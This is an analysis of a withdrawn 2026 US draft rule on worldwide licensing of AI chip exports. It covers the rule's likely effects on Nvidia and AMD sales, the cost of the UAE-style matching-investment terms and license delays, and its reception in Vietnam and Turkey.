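If officials had approved orders quickly, the draft would have meant mainly paperwork for most buyers, and chip sales might hardly have changed. Brokers' ratings were consistent with this view. IBTimes Australia reported around March 6 that the consensus rating for Nvidia was still "Buy", with an average 12-month price target of about $265, or 49 percent above that day's close. Morgan Stanley had made Nvidia its top pick among chip companies. However, several brokers, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, had raised their targets after Nvidia's results of February 25, before the terms of the draft became public, so their targets are weak evidence of what they thought of it.

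Chip companies' experience with licenses for China was discouraging. Starting in April 2025, AMD needed a license to sell its MI308 chip there, and it recorded about $800 million in charges in the second quarter, mostly for inventory it might be unable to sell. It resumed shipping the chip to China only in the fourth quarter, when those sales were about $390 million, according to AMD's results. Nvidia received its first licenses to sell H200s to Chinese customers in February 2026 but still had no revenue from them as of May 20. U.S. officials would probably have moved faster on an order from Germany or South Korea, and the Chinese government was also an obstacle to the H200 sales. Nvidia nonetheless warns that business opportunities can "evaporate" before a licensing process ends.

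Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a March 6 article in the data-center trade press, treated delay as a serious concern. Buyers of high-end chips already had to wait months, and a government review could have made the wait longer and less predictable. Developers would then have found it harder to plan their spending, since an unfinished data center costs money before it brings in revenue.

However, Nvidia's queue of customers might have protected it. As long as demand exceeded supply, the company could have sold a delayed buyer's chips to the next customer, so the delay would have hurt the foreign buyer much more than Nvidia.

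### How much of Nvidia's and AMD's sales the draft could have affected

Nvidia and AMD publish revenue by region, but neither reports where customers install the chips. The table shows their figures in billions of dollars. Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, appears twice because the company later changed its method. The older fiscal 2025 figures come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, the newer Nvidia figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and AMD's figures from its *Segment Reporting* (2026).

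| Region | Nvidia, fiscal 2025, by billing location | Nvidia, fiscal 2025, by headquarters | Nvidia, fiscal 2026, by headquarters | AMD, 2025, by billing location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 11.4 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 5.2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 7.8 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | included in "other" | included in "other" | 4.3 |
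| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 34.6 |

The billing location is where a customer receives its invoice. A company can have its invoices sent to a subsidiary in Singapore and install the chips somewhere else. When Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, the US share of its fiscal 2025 revenue rose from 47 to 59 percent, even though no chips had moved. Singapore, previously the second-largest market, was no longer listed separately.

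In fiscal 2026, customers with headquarters outside the United States accounted for 31 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Most of that came from Taiwan, where manufacturers build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 percent would be at most about $10 billion. Turkey, South Korea and all of Europe fall under "other", which was 2 percent of revenue.

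These figures may understate the draft's effect on Nvidia because they leave out a potentially large group of orders. When a US cloud provider buys chips for a data center in Europe, Nvidia counts the sale as American. Capacity noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have needed licenses for their foreign sites, as their international competitors would. The filings do not show how many chips those companies install abroad, so they do not give a reliable total for the sales the draft could have affected.

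The effect of reviews on Nvidia's revenue would depend on whether they delayed sales or ended them. If a tenth of its fiscal 2026 revenue had needed three-month reviews and every buyer had waited, about $5.4 billion would have arrived a quarter late, but none would have been lost. If every buyer had canceled and Nvidia had found no one else to take the chips, it would have lost $21.6 billion a year.

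AMD billed 67 percent of its 2025 sales outside the United States, but this is not comparable with Nvidia's 31 percent because the companies calculate the shares differently. AMD's figure also includes processors for PCs and game consoles, which the draft did not target. Its data-center business brought in $16.6 billion, or 48 percent of its revenue, including sales of general-purpose server processors as well as AI accelerators.

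### What the companies told investors about export rules

A month before Bloomberg's report on the draft, AMD warned in its annual report that the rules replacing the AI Diffusion Rule might require new licenses, delay shipments and weaken its position in foreign markets. Readers could learn from this that worldwide licensing could return, but not that it might come with an investment condition.

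In a filing published in May, more than two months after the Commerce Department withdrew the draft, Nvidia described the replacement rule's scope, timing and requirements as "uncertain". It warned that licenses might include "financial or economic requirements" that it or its customers could not or would not meet. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS had issued a narrower rule, which requires licenses for five more countries.

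Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to include even unlikely ones. This makes the warnings poor evidence of how likely Nvidia or AMD thought a strict rule was. The losses they had already recorded are more informative, because they show that a new license requirement can be expensive when a company has already built chips for a market it can no longer supply. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the government began to require licenses for the H20 in April 2025. AMD's charges for the MI308 that year came to about $440 million, after it reversed some of them.

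### What the industry said in public

Nvidia and AMD did not immediately respond when Alper and Nellis asked for comment on March 5. They may still have been concerned. Both depended on the Commerce Department for licenses to sell to China, and they could object privately to the department's unpublished draft.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spoke to journalists for nearly two hours on March 17, four days after the withdrawal. SiliconANGLE's account covers his answers on orders from China and the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, but includes no comment from him on the draft. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* reports that he said he was trying to balance Nvidia's global market share with compliance with export controls.

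Huang had been more direct about the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 he praised President Trump for reversing it and called its aim "exactly the wrong goal", according to BNN Bloomberg. In another interview before the draft, quoted by PC Gamer, he said any new rule should help "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world". Worldwide licensing would have been hard to reconcile with that.

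The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main US trade group, had also opposed worldwide licensing. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, said the group was "deeply disappointed" by the AI Diffusion Rule. The group criticized the rule's global restrictions and "onerous" licensing requirements. The same objection could apply to the March draft, at least for the allies that the earlier rule had largely exempted.

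### The White House official's objection

The most useful comment for investors came from a White House official, who told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". The official added that it also did not fit the administration's policy of encouraging American AI exports.

Investors had reason to doubt that the rule would take effect, because the Commerce Department's draft still had to pass a review by the White House budget office and the president could have stopped it at any point. An investor could therefore have held on to Nvidia shares even while expecting the rule to do serious damage if it took effect.

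There was also reason for caution because the official was anonymous and the administration was evidently divided, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had signed off on the draft. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how many chips other countries received. An investor could reasonably have expected this draft to fail and a later rule to make foreign buyers negotiate for their chips.

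## Would matching investment have doubled the cost for foreign data centers?

Matching investment would probably not have doubled the cost of a foreign data center. Tom's Hardware warned that the requirement could double the cost of chips, but a buyer that invests in a US data center owns an asset, so its cost is only the money it never gets back. The condition would have applied only to a company with about 200,000 GB300s in one country, and few known projects outside the United States were that large. Buyers of smaller clusters would mainly have faced a wait for their license. On the assumptions below, a wait of three to six months would have added 1 to 5 percent to a project's cost.

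### The warnings in Tom's Hardware

Anton Shilov warned in Tom's Hardware that accelerators would become "2X more expensive" for companies in other countries if the United States set the same terms for those countries as it had for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Recent licenses let Nvidia and Cerebras, another AI chipmaker, supply the UAE. He wrote that the licenses required the UAE to invest one dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own.

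His colleague Jon Martindale went further in Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, writing that the terms had "effectively doubled" the price for the UAE. He thought they gave buyers a reason to look for alternatives, especially since Washington might change the rules again at any time. But he expected buyers to pay in the near term, because they had no clear alternative to Nvidia for training new models. Alternatives existed for inference (running a finished model), so buyers would probably have switched there first.

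Pease, an analyst at the advisory firm Aragon Research, similarly argued in *Semiconductor Export Rules Mandate Foreign Investment in USA* that investment conditions could speed up the development of chips outside the United States and eventually reduce American chip makers' market share. Neither he nor Martindale estimated how large a surcharge would make buyers switch. A 10 percent surcharge would give buyers much less reason to switch than a 100 percent surcharge, so their argument depends on Shilov's arithmetic.

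### What the Gulf states agreed to

The one-to-one ratio comes from an AI agreement that the United States and the UAE signed in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), says that the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE also promised to prevent the diversion of American technology.

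The same day, the two governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department (2025), it would be the largest AI campus outside the United States, and the Emirati AI company G42 would lead the consortium building it. Fortune (2025) had reported two days earlier that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027.

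Accounts of the deal differ on what the UAE had to match. The White House described a match in the size and power of data centers. *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Malaysia's *The Star*, said the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. Shilov described a match for all spending on domestic AI infrastructure, which would cost considerably more because it includes buildings and power equipment.

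The first licenses took nearly five months. In October 2025 BIS approved exports worth several billion dollars, after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. The buyers were American companies with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 received nothing in this round, although it was due to get a fifth of the chips. The Star reported that some Emirati officials were frustrated with the pace, and that further licenses would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed.

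G42 got its approval on November 19, when the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that it and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain had some of its chips by December. The UAE's ambassador to the United States did not announce the arrival of a first batch in the UAE until May 8, 2026, almost a year after the agreement, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

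The investment condition explains only part of this delay. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfill its pledges before the department authorized sales. It also describes disputes within the US administration and concern about the UAE's relationship with China. A country with weaker ties to China might have received its licenses sooner under the same investment terms.

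It is less certain that Saudi Arabia accepted the same ratio. Tom's Hardware wrote after the draft's withdrawal that the matching terms reportedly applied to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but the White House and Bloomberg described the match only for the UAE.

In July 2026 the United States dropped the license requirement for many buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026), gives license-free access to Emirati government agencies, to the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and to eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, and they must reapply if they have not become US companies by then. The rule contains no matching ratio, but it describes the new access as consistent with the May 2025 agreement,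 so the two governments may still expect the UAE to keep its investment promise.

### Why a dollar invested is not a dollar lost

Shilov's figure would be right if the UAE had paid a tax of one dollar for each dollar of chips. An investor, by contrast, receives income from a US data center and can later sell its share. If the match applies to the price of the chips, the surcharge is:

surcharge = matching ratio × share of the investment not recovered

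At a one-to-one ratio, a buyer that recovers none of its investment pays a 100 percent surcharge, as Shilov calculated. A buyer that recovers 90 percent pays a 10 percent surcharge, and one that recovers all of it pays no surcharge.

"Recovered" has to include the time value of money. Suppose a buyer gets its dollar back after five years with no profit, but could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere. The repayment is worth 62 cents today, so the surcharge is 38 percent.

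The UAE had a good chance of recovering most of its investment. The White House's wording allowed the UAE to finance data centers, so a loan with interest would have counted. Emirati investors were also putting money into foreign data centers, including one near Paris, without being required to. The condition adds no cost for a buyer that would have made the same US investment anyway. The UAE may have been at least partly in this position, because in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, it had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

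The cost would also have depended on how generously officials counted investments. The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion for 2023. Three years later, BIS valued it at over $1 trillion in the Federal Register. Investment is unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold, so the second figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of assets. If officials accepted pledges as matching investment, a buyer could have met the condition long before it spent the money.

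Other buyers might have done worse. A company that must invest by a deadline has little bargaining power, and sellers of US data center projects would have known about the deadline. US officials might also have steered the money toward projects that private investors had turned down. A cloud provider with no experience in the United States would have had to hire a local partner or accept a minority stake that is hard to sell.

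Shilov's estimate could also be too low. A foreign data center might cost $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips. If the match applies to the whole project, as it does in Shilov's description of the UAE's terms, the buyer would have to invest $10 billion in the United States, or 167 percent of its chip bill. If the buyer lost that entire investment, the chips would in effect cost 2.67 times as much. If it recovered 90 percent, it would lose $1 billion, which would add 17 percent to the chip bill and 10 percent to the cost of the project.

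### An example with 200,000 GB300s

Nvidia sells GB300s mostly in racks, cabinet-sized systems that each contain 72 of the chips plus processors, cooling and networking. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price of a rack at just under $5.0 million, or about $69,000 per chip, based on purchase orders from that summer. At that price, the 2,778 racks needed for a cluster of 200,000 chips would cost $13.9 billion.

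The table shows what matching investment would add, as a percentage of the chip bill. The ratios and recovery rates are assumptions, because the reports on the draft gave neither. The last row also assumes that chips make up 60 percent of the project's cost, as in the $10 billion example.

| What the buyer matches | Required US investment | Cost if half is recovered | Cost if 90% is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
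| Chips, 25 cents per dollar | $3.5 billion (25%) | $1.7 billion (13%) | $0.3 billion (2.5%) |
| Chips, 50 cents per dollar | $6.9 billion (50%) | $3.5 billion (25%) | $0.7 billion (5%) |
| Chips, one to one | $13.9 billion (100%) | $6.9 billion (50%) | $1.4 billion (10%) |
| Whole project, one to one | $23.1 billion (167%) | $11.6 billion (83%) | $2.3 billion (17%) |

If the buyer recovers nothing, its cost is the full amount in the second column.

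The dollar amounts depend on the price of a rack, but the percentages do not. Data Gravity's figure is based on small orders, and a buyer of 2,778 racks would probably get a discount. But a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* put the price at $6 million to $6.5 million per rack, which would raise the chip bill to between $16.7 billion and $18.1 billion.

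A data center also has costs that matching investment would leave unchanged, such as electricity. Data Gravity estimates that an hour of computing on one GB300 costs the operator $2.88. This assumes that the racks last five years, that customers use them 80 percent of the time and that the operator rents space in an existing building. The estimate leaves out interest. Adding a one-to-one match on the price of the rack gives these results:

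- With 90 percent of the investment recovered, the hourly cost rises by 7 percent, to $3.08.
- With half recovered, it rises by 34 percent, to $3.87.
- With nothing recovered, it rises by 69 percent, to $4.86.

If the match covered only the chips, a buyer's computing costs would not have doubled even if it lost its entire US investment. If the match covered the whole project, costs would have doubled once the buyer lost about 87 percent of the investment. For comparison, Data Gravity calculates an hourly cost of $3.84 for an operator whose racks are in use only 60 percent of the time. Having too few customers to fill the racks would therefore be about as expensive as losing half of an investment that matched the cost of the chips one-to-one.

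### Raising twice the capital

A buyer would have had to find the money for the US investment before recovering any of it. For some companies, this would have been a bigger obstacle than the eventual loss.

A company that could raise $13.9 billion, just enough for 200,000 chips, could afford only 100,000 if it had to set aside a matching dollar for every dollar it spent on chips. It would do much better to order slightly fewer than 200,000 and owe no matching investment. Unless the match applied only to chips above the threshold, the last few chips that took the company over it would have cost an extra $1.4 billion, assuming a one-to-one match with 90 percent recovered. Many companies would probably have treated the threshold as a limit on how many chips they owned in one country.

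A company that can borrow the extra money still has to pay interest on it. If it borrows $13.9 billion at 9 percent interest and its US data center earns 7 percent, it loses 2 percent a year, or about $280 million. After five years it has lost $1.4 billion, a tenth of its chip bill, even if it then sells the data center for what it paid. Both rates are assumptions, but the example shows how a sound investment can produce the 10 percent surcharge in the table. The added debt can also lead lenders to charge a higher rate on the project at home.

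The UAE was unusually able to afford this. At Data Gravity's price, 500,000 GB300s a year would cost about $35 billion, so a one-to-one match would require another $35 billion. The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year, four times that amount. The pledge is still very large for a country with an annual GDP of roughly $540 billion (Fortune, 2025), and The Star reported that the UAE had not divided it into specific projects. But much of the money belongs to state funds that invest abroad anyway. A private cloud provider has no such fund and would have had to persuade its government or outside investors to provide the money.

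### Who would have reached the threshold

The UAE had to match investment for far smaller orders than the draft specified. G42's license covered 35,000 GB300s, less than a fifth of the draft's threshold. Shilov's comparison with the UAE therefore makes the draft look harsher than it was for most buyers, although he mentioned the threshold.

Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data center. At the same ratio, 200,000 would need about 570 megawatts. Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus to open, was likely to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to DealStreetAsia's *'Stargate UAE' AI data centre to come online in 2026*. The full 5-gigawatt campus could hold about 1.75 million chips, but several companies would own them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the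 advanced chips in the UAE.

Nscale would have owed no matching investment for its plan to supply Microsoft from 200,000 GB300s, because it planned to spread the chips over four sites in the United States and Europe. Chips at an American site need no export license, and Nscale would have stayed below the threshold of 200,000 chips in every other country. It would still have needed preclearance for any European country where it installed more than 1,000 chips.

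Martindale named Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI among the companies that the investment condition would affect. The condition would have applied only to their sites abroad. The press accounts did not explain whether an American company would have owed matching investment for a foreign site, or whether the money it was already spending at home would count. If that spending counted, the largest American cloud providers could have met the condition without spending more.

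In the UAE, the host government had promised to invest in the US, while American companies received the first licenses. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration and planned to invest $15.2 billion there. If other governments had followed this pattern, their taxpayers or state funds would have carried the risk of the US investment, and an American company would have owned the data center.

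The condition could also have pushed foreign AI developers to rent chips rather than buy them. A developer that needed 250,000 chips in one country could have rented them from two or three cloud providers, each below the threshold. It would have paid the providers' profit margin but would not have needed to raise money for a US data center.

### What a license wait would have cost smaller buyers

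Far more buyers would have fallen between 1,000 and 200,000 chips, where the draft required preclearance and a license but no investment. Shilov wrote in his first article on the draft, Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, that tougher requirements would delay construction of larger installations.

The cost of a delay depends on how much the buyer has already spent. A cluster of 50,000 GB300s would cost $3.5 billion at Data Gravity's price. If chips are again 60 percent of the total, the project costs $5.8 billion, including $2.3 billion for the building, power supply and other equipment. In this example, the company pays 10 percent a year for its capital, and the building stands finished but empty while officials review the license.

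| Length of the wait | Cost if the buyer has paid only for the building | Cost if it has also paid for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $58 million (1% of the project) | $145 million (2.5%) |
| 6 months | $116 million (2%) | $289 million (5%) |
| 12 months | $231 million (4%) | $579 million (10%) |

The second column is more realistic if the buyer can delay payment until the license arrives. A buyer that had paid in advance would also lose money as the chips aged. If they have a useful life of five years, three months in a warehouse use up a twentieth of their value, or another $174 million. Data Gravity points out that rental prices fall with each new generation of chips, so the first months tend to be the most profitable.

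In practice, the delay could have cost much less. Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center took an average of 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, and about two years in the United States. A company that applied for its license when construction began might have had an answer long before it needed the chips. Officials could also have reviewed the application during the months buyers already had to wait for high-end chips, so the review would have left the building empty only if it took longer than both construction and that wait.

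Applying early would not remove the risk of a refusal. With a 5 percent chance of refusal, and a loss of half the $2.3 billion spent on the building if that happens, the company's expected loss is $58 million, as much as a three-month wait would cost. Lenders might withhold their money until the license is certain, which would delay the start of construction.

In Just Security's model, a data center in the UAE becomes less profitable than one in the United States if construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10 percent and war insurance adds 0.5 percent of the investment each year. The model combines these changes, so it does not show the effect of a six-month delay alone. It was also designed to study the war, and a license review would not damage ports or raise insurance premiums.

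### Disclosure and inspections

In its July 2026 rule on the UAE, BIS assumes that a license application takes 29.7 minutes and that 50 fewer applications a year would save companies $950. That estimate covers filling in the form, but a company applying for 50,000 chips would also have to pay lawyers, collect information about its customers and prepare for visits. Even so, a compliance team of five people at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of the $5.8 billion project.

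Disclosure could be much more expensive if it made customers leave. In the UAE, G42 is testing a system that gives US partners a real-time view of the American AI chips it uses, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The system tracks every workload on a cluster so that US officials can check who is using it. The embassy presents this as a voluntary step that builds trust, but a bank or foreign ministry that rents computing power might see it as a reason to choose another provider.

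The draft apparently asked for less than this. Press accounts mentioned disclosure of a company's business activities and possible site visits, but not real-time tracking of customers' work. No one can reliably price these conditions without knowing what officials would have asked to see. The cost might have been close to zero for a provider that serves mainly private companies, but a provider that advertises its independence from the United States could have lost its main selling point.

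### Sovereignty and project risk

The data-center trade publication Capacity saw this as a problem for governments too. It wrote that governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to national AI plans, much of it on the assumption that they could buy Nvidia chips. Some of these plans were meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which is hard to reconcile with asking Washington for permission to build. These governments already depended on American companies for the chips, but the draft would have made that dependence more visible and given US officials regular opportunities to use it as leverage.

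Pease advised companies with large international operations to use more than one AI supplier and to consider local computing options, so that a sudden refusal or a higher price would do less damage. However, a company that splits its orders may lose volume discounts and has to adapt its software to different chips.

A single calculation of the surcharge also leaves out the risk that terms change during a project. Companies often build large data centers in stages and order chips for each stage separately. The UAE received its first licenses in October 2025 without knowing when the next ones would come or what investment they would require. A company in that position might have a finished building half full of Nvidia chips, and would find it very hard to refuse new conditions for the other half.

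## Reports from Vietnam and Turkey

News media in Vietnam and Turkey seem to have published very little about how the draft rule would affect local buyers. Their reports mostly repeated foreign news or discussed share prices. US regulations are a better guide to the likely effects. These would have differed between the two countries because only Vietnamese buyers already needed a license for advanced Nvidia chips. For a buyer of a few thousand chips in either country, the limit of 1,000 GB300s would have mattered far more than matching investment.

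### What local media reported

On March 16, three days after the Commerce Department withdrew the draft, a trade information site run by the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry republished Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule On Global AI Chip Exports* (2026). The unsigned English-language article summarizes a Reuters report. It mentions the conditions for orders above 200,000 chips but not the terms for smaller orders, and it does not discuss Vietnam.

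Other media also emphasized the largest orders. *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules, 200K+ Units Need Investment* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, has only the top threshold in its headline. Under the draft rule, a Vietnamese company planning to buy 2,000 GB300s would have needed preclearance, and perhaps a promise from its government, but it could easily have concluded from such reports that the rule did not apply to it.

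Ban Chính sách, Chiến lược Trung ương's *Điểm tin khoa học công nghệ, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2026) is a weekly technology digest for Vietnamese officials from the Communist Party's Central Policy and Strategy Commission. At least seven of the 19 items in the issue for March 3 to 9 are credited to Reuters, but none covers the US draft rule, which Reuters had reported on March 5. The editors may have missed the rule or thought its terms too uncertain. The issue does include items on a British parliamentary committee's views on copyright and AI training and on an American promise to ease export controls on Vietnam.

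In Turkey, Ergin (2026) covered the news on March 5 for the cryptocurrency site COINTURK. He wrote about Nvidia's shares and Bitcoin, and warned that markets remained "vulnerable to external shocks and policy risks". If the article's 8:51 p.m. timestamp is in Turkish time, he published it at 12:51 p.m. in New York, more than three hours before the US stock market closed.

There may have been more local analysis than this. Articles in Vietnamese and Turkish are harder to find from abroad than those in English, and companies may have discussed the draft privately. Buyers may have worried about the draft even if the press ignored it. Local journalists had no official text and only eight days to cover the draft before its withdrawal.

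### Vietnam's existing license requirement

BIS sorts countries into groups according to the risks it sees in exporting to them. Countries in group D1 raise national security concerns, while those in D3 raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. In October 2023, BIS announced that exporters would need a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in groups D1, D4 and D5, except Israel.

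Tri Duc (2023) explained the rule in *US restricts China’s access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted*, an article for the Vietnamese business news site The Investor. The article, based on an Nvidia filing, noted that Vietnam was in groups D1 and D3. The licensing requirement took effect that November and covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and even the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Nvidia warned that licensing might make it harder to support existing customers.

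Tri Duc gave January 1, 2026 as the rule's end date, but according to Covington's briefing, the United States was still enforcing the license requirement that month. The withdrawal of the March draft left that requirement in place.

Press accounts did not explain whether the draft rule would have replaced these controls or added to them for Vietnam and the other countries already covered.

If Vietnam had moved to the new terms, a buyer of 500 GB300s there might have gotten a fast review or an exemption instead of needing an ordinary license. A buyer of 5,000 would have needed preclearance as well as the license. If both sets of rules had applied to Vietnam instead, even the small buyer would have gained nothing.

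### What Trump promised on February 20

President Trump met Tô Lâm, the general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party, at the White House on February 20. According to the business news site index.vn, Trump said he would direct US agencies to take Vietnam off the strategic export control list, which Vietnamese media identified as "D1–D3". In the commission's digest, he said only that he would direct them to consider doing so. Either way, Trump's statement did not change the license requirement, because BIS would first have had to amend its country groups.

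Vietnamese reports presented the promise mainly as an opportunity to make chips. WTO Center's *US easing curbs opens new chapter for Viet Nam’s chip industry* (2026) republished a story by the state broadcaster VOV, based on an article in the technology magazine Rest of World. Sujai Shivakumar of CSIS told the magazine that the United States was clearing the way for Vietnam to obtain the American software and tools needed for advanced chipmaking. Vietnam could then do more design and manufacturing instead of mostly assembling chips.

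A Vietnamese official had already focused on production in early 2025, when the Trump administration was considering limits on AI chip sales to China. Võ Xuân Hoài, deputy director of the National Innovation Centre, said the limits would not affect Vietnam's cooperation with the United States on making chips, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam’s chip production to benefit from Trump’s policies*.

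Vietnam would have needed foreign AI accelerators for years even with better access to American tools. In January 2026 Viettel, a telecom company run by the military, began building its first chip factory. It plans to make 32-nanometer chips and be fully operational in 2028, while manufacturers of the most advanced chips already use 2- or 3-nanometer processes. Semiconductor engineers are also scarce. According to index.vn, Nicholas Chapman of Tohoku University in Japan said Vietnam had about 7,000 and wanted 50,000 by 2030, although training one can take four to eight years.

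The promise could also have helped Vietnamese companies that buy AI chips. The 2023 license requirement applied to Vietnam because the country was in group D1. Removing Vietnam from D1 would have ended that requirement, so a Vietnamese cloud provider could have bought Nvidia's chips without a license for as long as the United States did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Removing Vietnam only from D3 would have made no difference for AI chips.

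The draft would have canceled most of this benefit. The Commerce Department sent it to the White House for review on February 26, six days after Trump's promise. Under worldwide licensing, large Vietnamese buyers would have needed permission for AI chips even if Vietnam had been removed from the list. But press accounts described no new limits on design software or chipmaking tools. The promise would therefore have kept most of the value that Vietnamese commentators saw in it, which may help explain why the draft attracted little attention in Vietnam.

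The draft might even have made Vietnam more competitive as a location for data centers. In March 2026 a cloud provider needed a license to put Nvidia chips in Vietnam, but not in Malaysia or Thailand. Worldwide licensing would have removed Malaysia and Thailand's advantage. In November BIS began requiring licenses for both countries, along with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Johnson reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that companies in those countries would divert chips elsewhere.

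That concern also casts doubt on one benefit that index.vn expected from the February promise. The site suggested that European and Asian companies might use Vietnam as an alternative route for exporting sensitive technology. If Vietnam had become a larger intermediary, US officials could have treated that as a reason for stricter checks.

### Turkey's position

Most Turkish buyers apparently did not need a license for advanced Nvidia chips in March 2026, because the older controls did not cover Turkey.

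Advice from the law firm O’Melveny in May 2025 supports this conclusion. The firm wrote that American companies could keep shipping chips to countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped, such as India and Switzerland, without additional license reviews. That general advice would not be enough on its own, because the firm's examples also include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were still subject to the older controls. Turkey also had exceptions, including subsidiaries of Chinese companies and any company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations under special export restrictions.

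The Turkish government had large ambitions for AI but was still setting up the institutions to pursue them. In December 2025, Industry and Technology Minister Mehmet Fatih Kacır said Turkey would become "one of the leading countries in the field of artificial intelligence", according to Daily Sabah (2025). A new public AI directorate would identify what institutions needed, build data-sharing infrastructure and define quality standards for datasets. At that stage, the government would have found it hard to judge whether its future orders would exceed 1,000 chips.

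*U.S. Accused of Embedding Trackers in AI Chip Exports*, an article on the Turkish defense news site TurDef, mentions that Turkey had "privileged access" to chips through a deal with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies make many AI chips and servers, so such a deal could help with supply. But it could not have exempted Turkish buyers from the draft rule, because US export controls also cover shipments between foreign countries.

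The TurDef article is mainly about a Reuters report that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Turkish companies that had read about this might have been wary of the draft's exemption for small orders, which required the exporter to monitor the chips. The buyer would at least have known about this monitoring in advance.

### How much a small buyer could have ordered

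The table compares the rules in force in March 2026 with the draft. The last column is based on Bloomberg's account, except for the government assurances for 5,000 chips, which Reuters reported. It is also based on the assumption that the draft would have replaced the older controls for Vietnam.

| Order | Vietnam, March 2026 | Turkey, March 2026 | Either country under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
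| 500 GB300s | License | Usually no license | Fast review or exemption |
| 5,000 GB300s | License | Usually no license | Preclearance, license and perhaps government assurances |
| 250,000 GB300s in one country | License | Usually no license | License, government assurances and matching investment |

A company could have built a modest data center within the limit of 1,000 GB300s. It could have bought 13 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 936 chips. The racks would cost about $65 million at Data Gravity's price. They would need about 2.7 megawatts of power, based on Just Security's estimate for larger sites.

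That is far more than a startup could normally afford. In March 2026, Ho Chi Minh City approved plans for a venture fund with initial capital of 500 billion dong (about $19 million) to support 50 to 150 young companies by 2035. All $19 million would buy only about 275 GB300s. The limit would have mattered mostly to telecom companies, cloud providers and national computing centers.

The Vietnamese reports on the draft and on Trump's promise do not mention how many AI chips Viettel or FPT, one of the country's largest technology companies, planned to buy. The type of chip would also have mattered. An order of 3,000 H100s would have counted as about 790 GB300s, below the limit, if officials had adjusted for performance, but it would have been three times the limit if they had counted every chip as one.

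A company that expanded in stages, say by buying 13 racks and later ordering 13 more, would have had a further problem. If officials counted all the chips at the site, the second order would have brought the total to 1,872 and required preclearance. If they counted each order separately, both might have qualified for the exemption, but the required software could have prevented the company from linking the two groups of chips. A provider that runs finished models for many customers would have lost little, because it can divide the work between separate groups. But a university or company that wanted to train a large model on all the chips together might have had to apply for a license.

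The government assurances that Reuters described could have been a particular obstacle in Vietnam. The Vietnamese government tries to be a trusted partner to many countries while staying out of the rivalry between the major powers, according to index.vn. It might have hesitated to make security promises to Washington about a domestic company's computers. Business disclosures and visits by US officials could also have been more sensitive at Viettel than at FPT because of Viettel's ties to the military.

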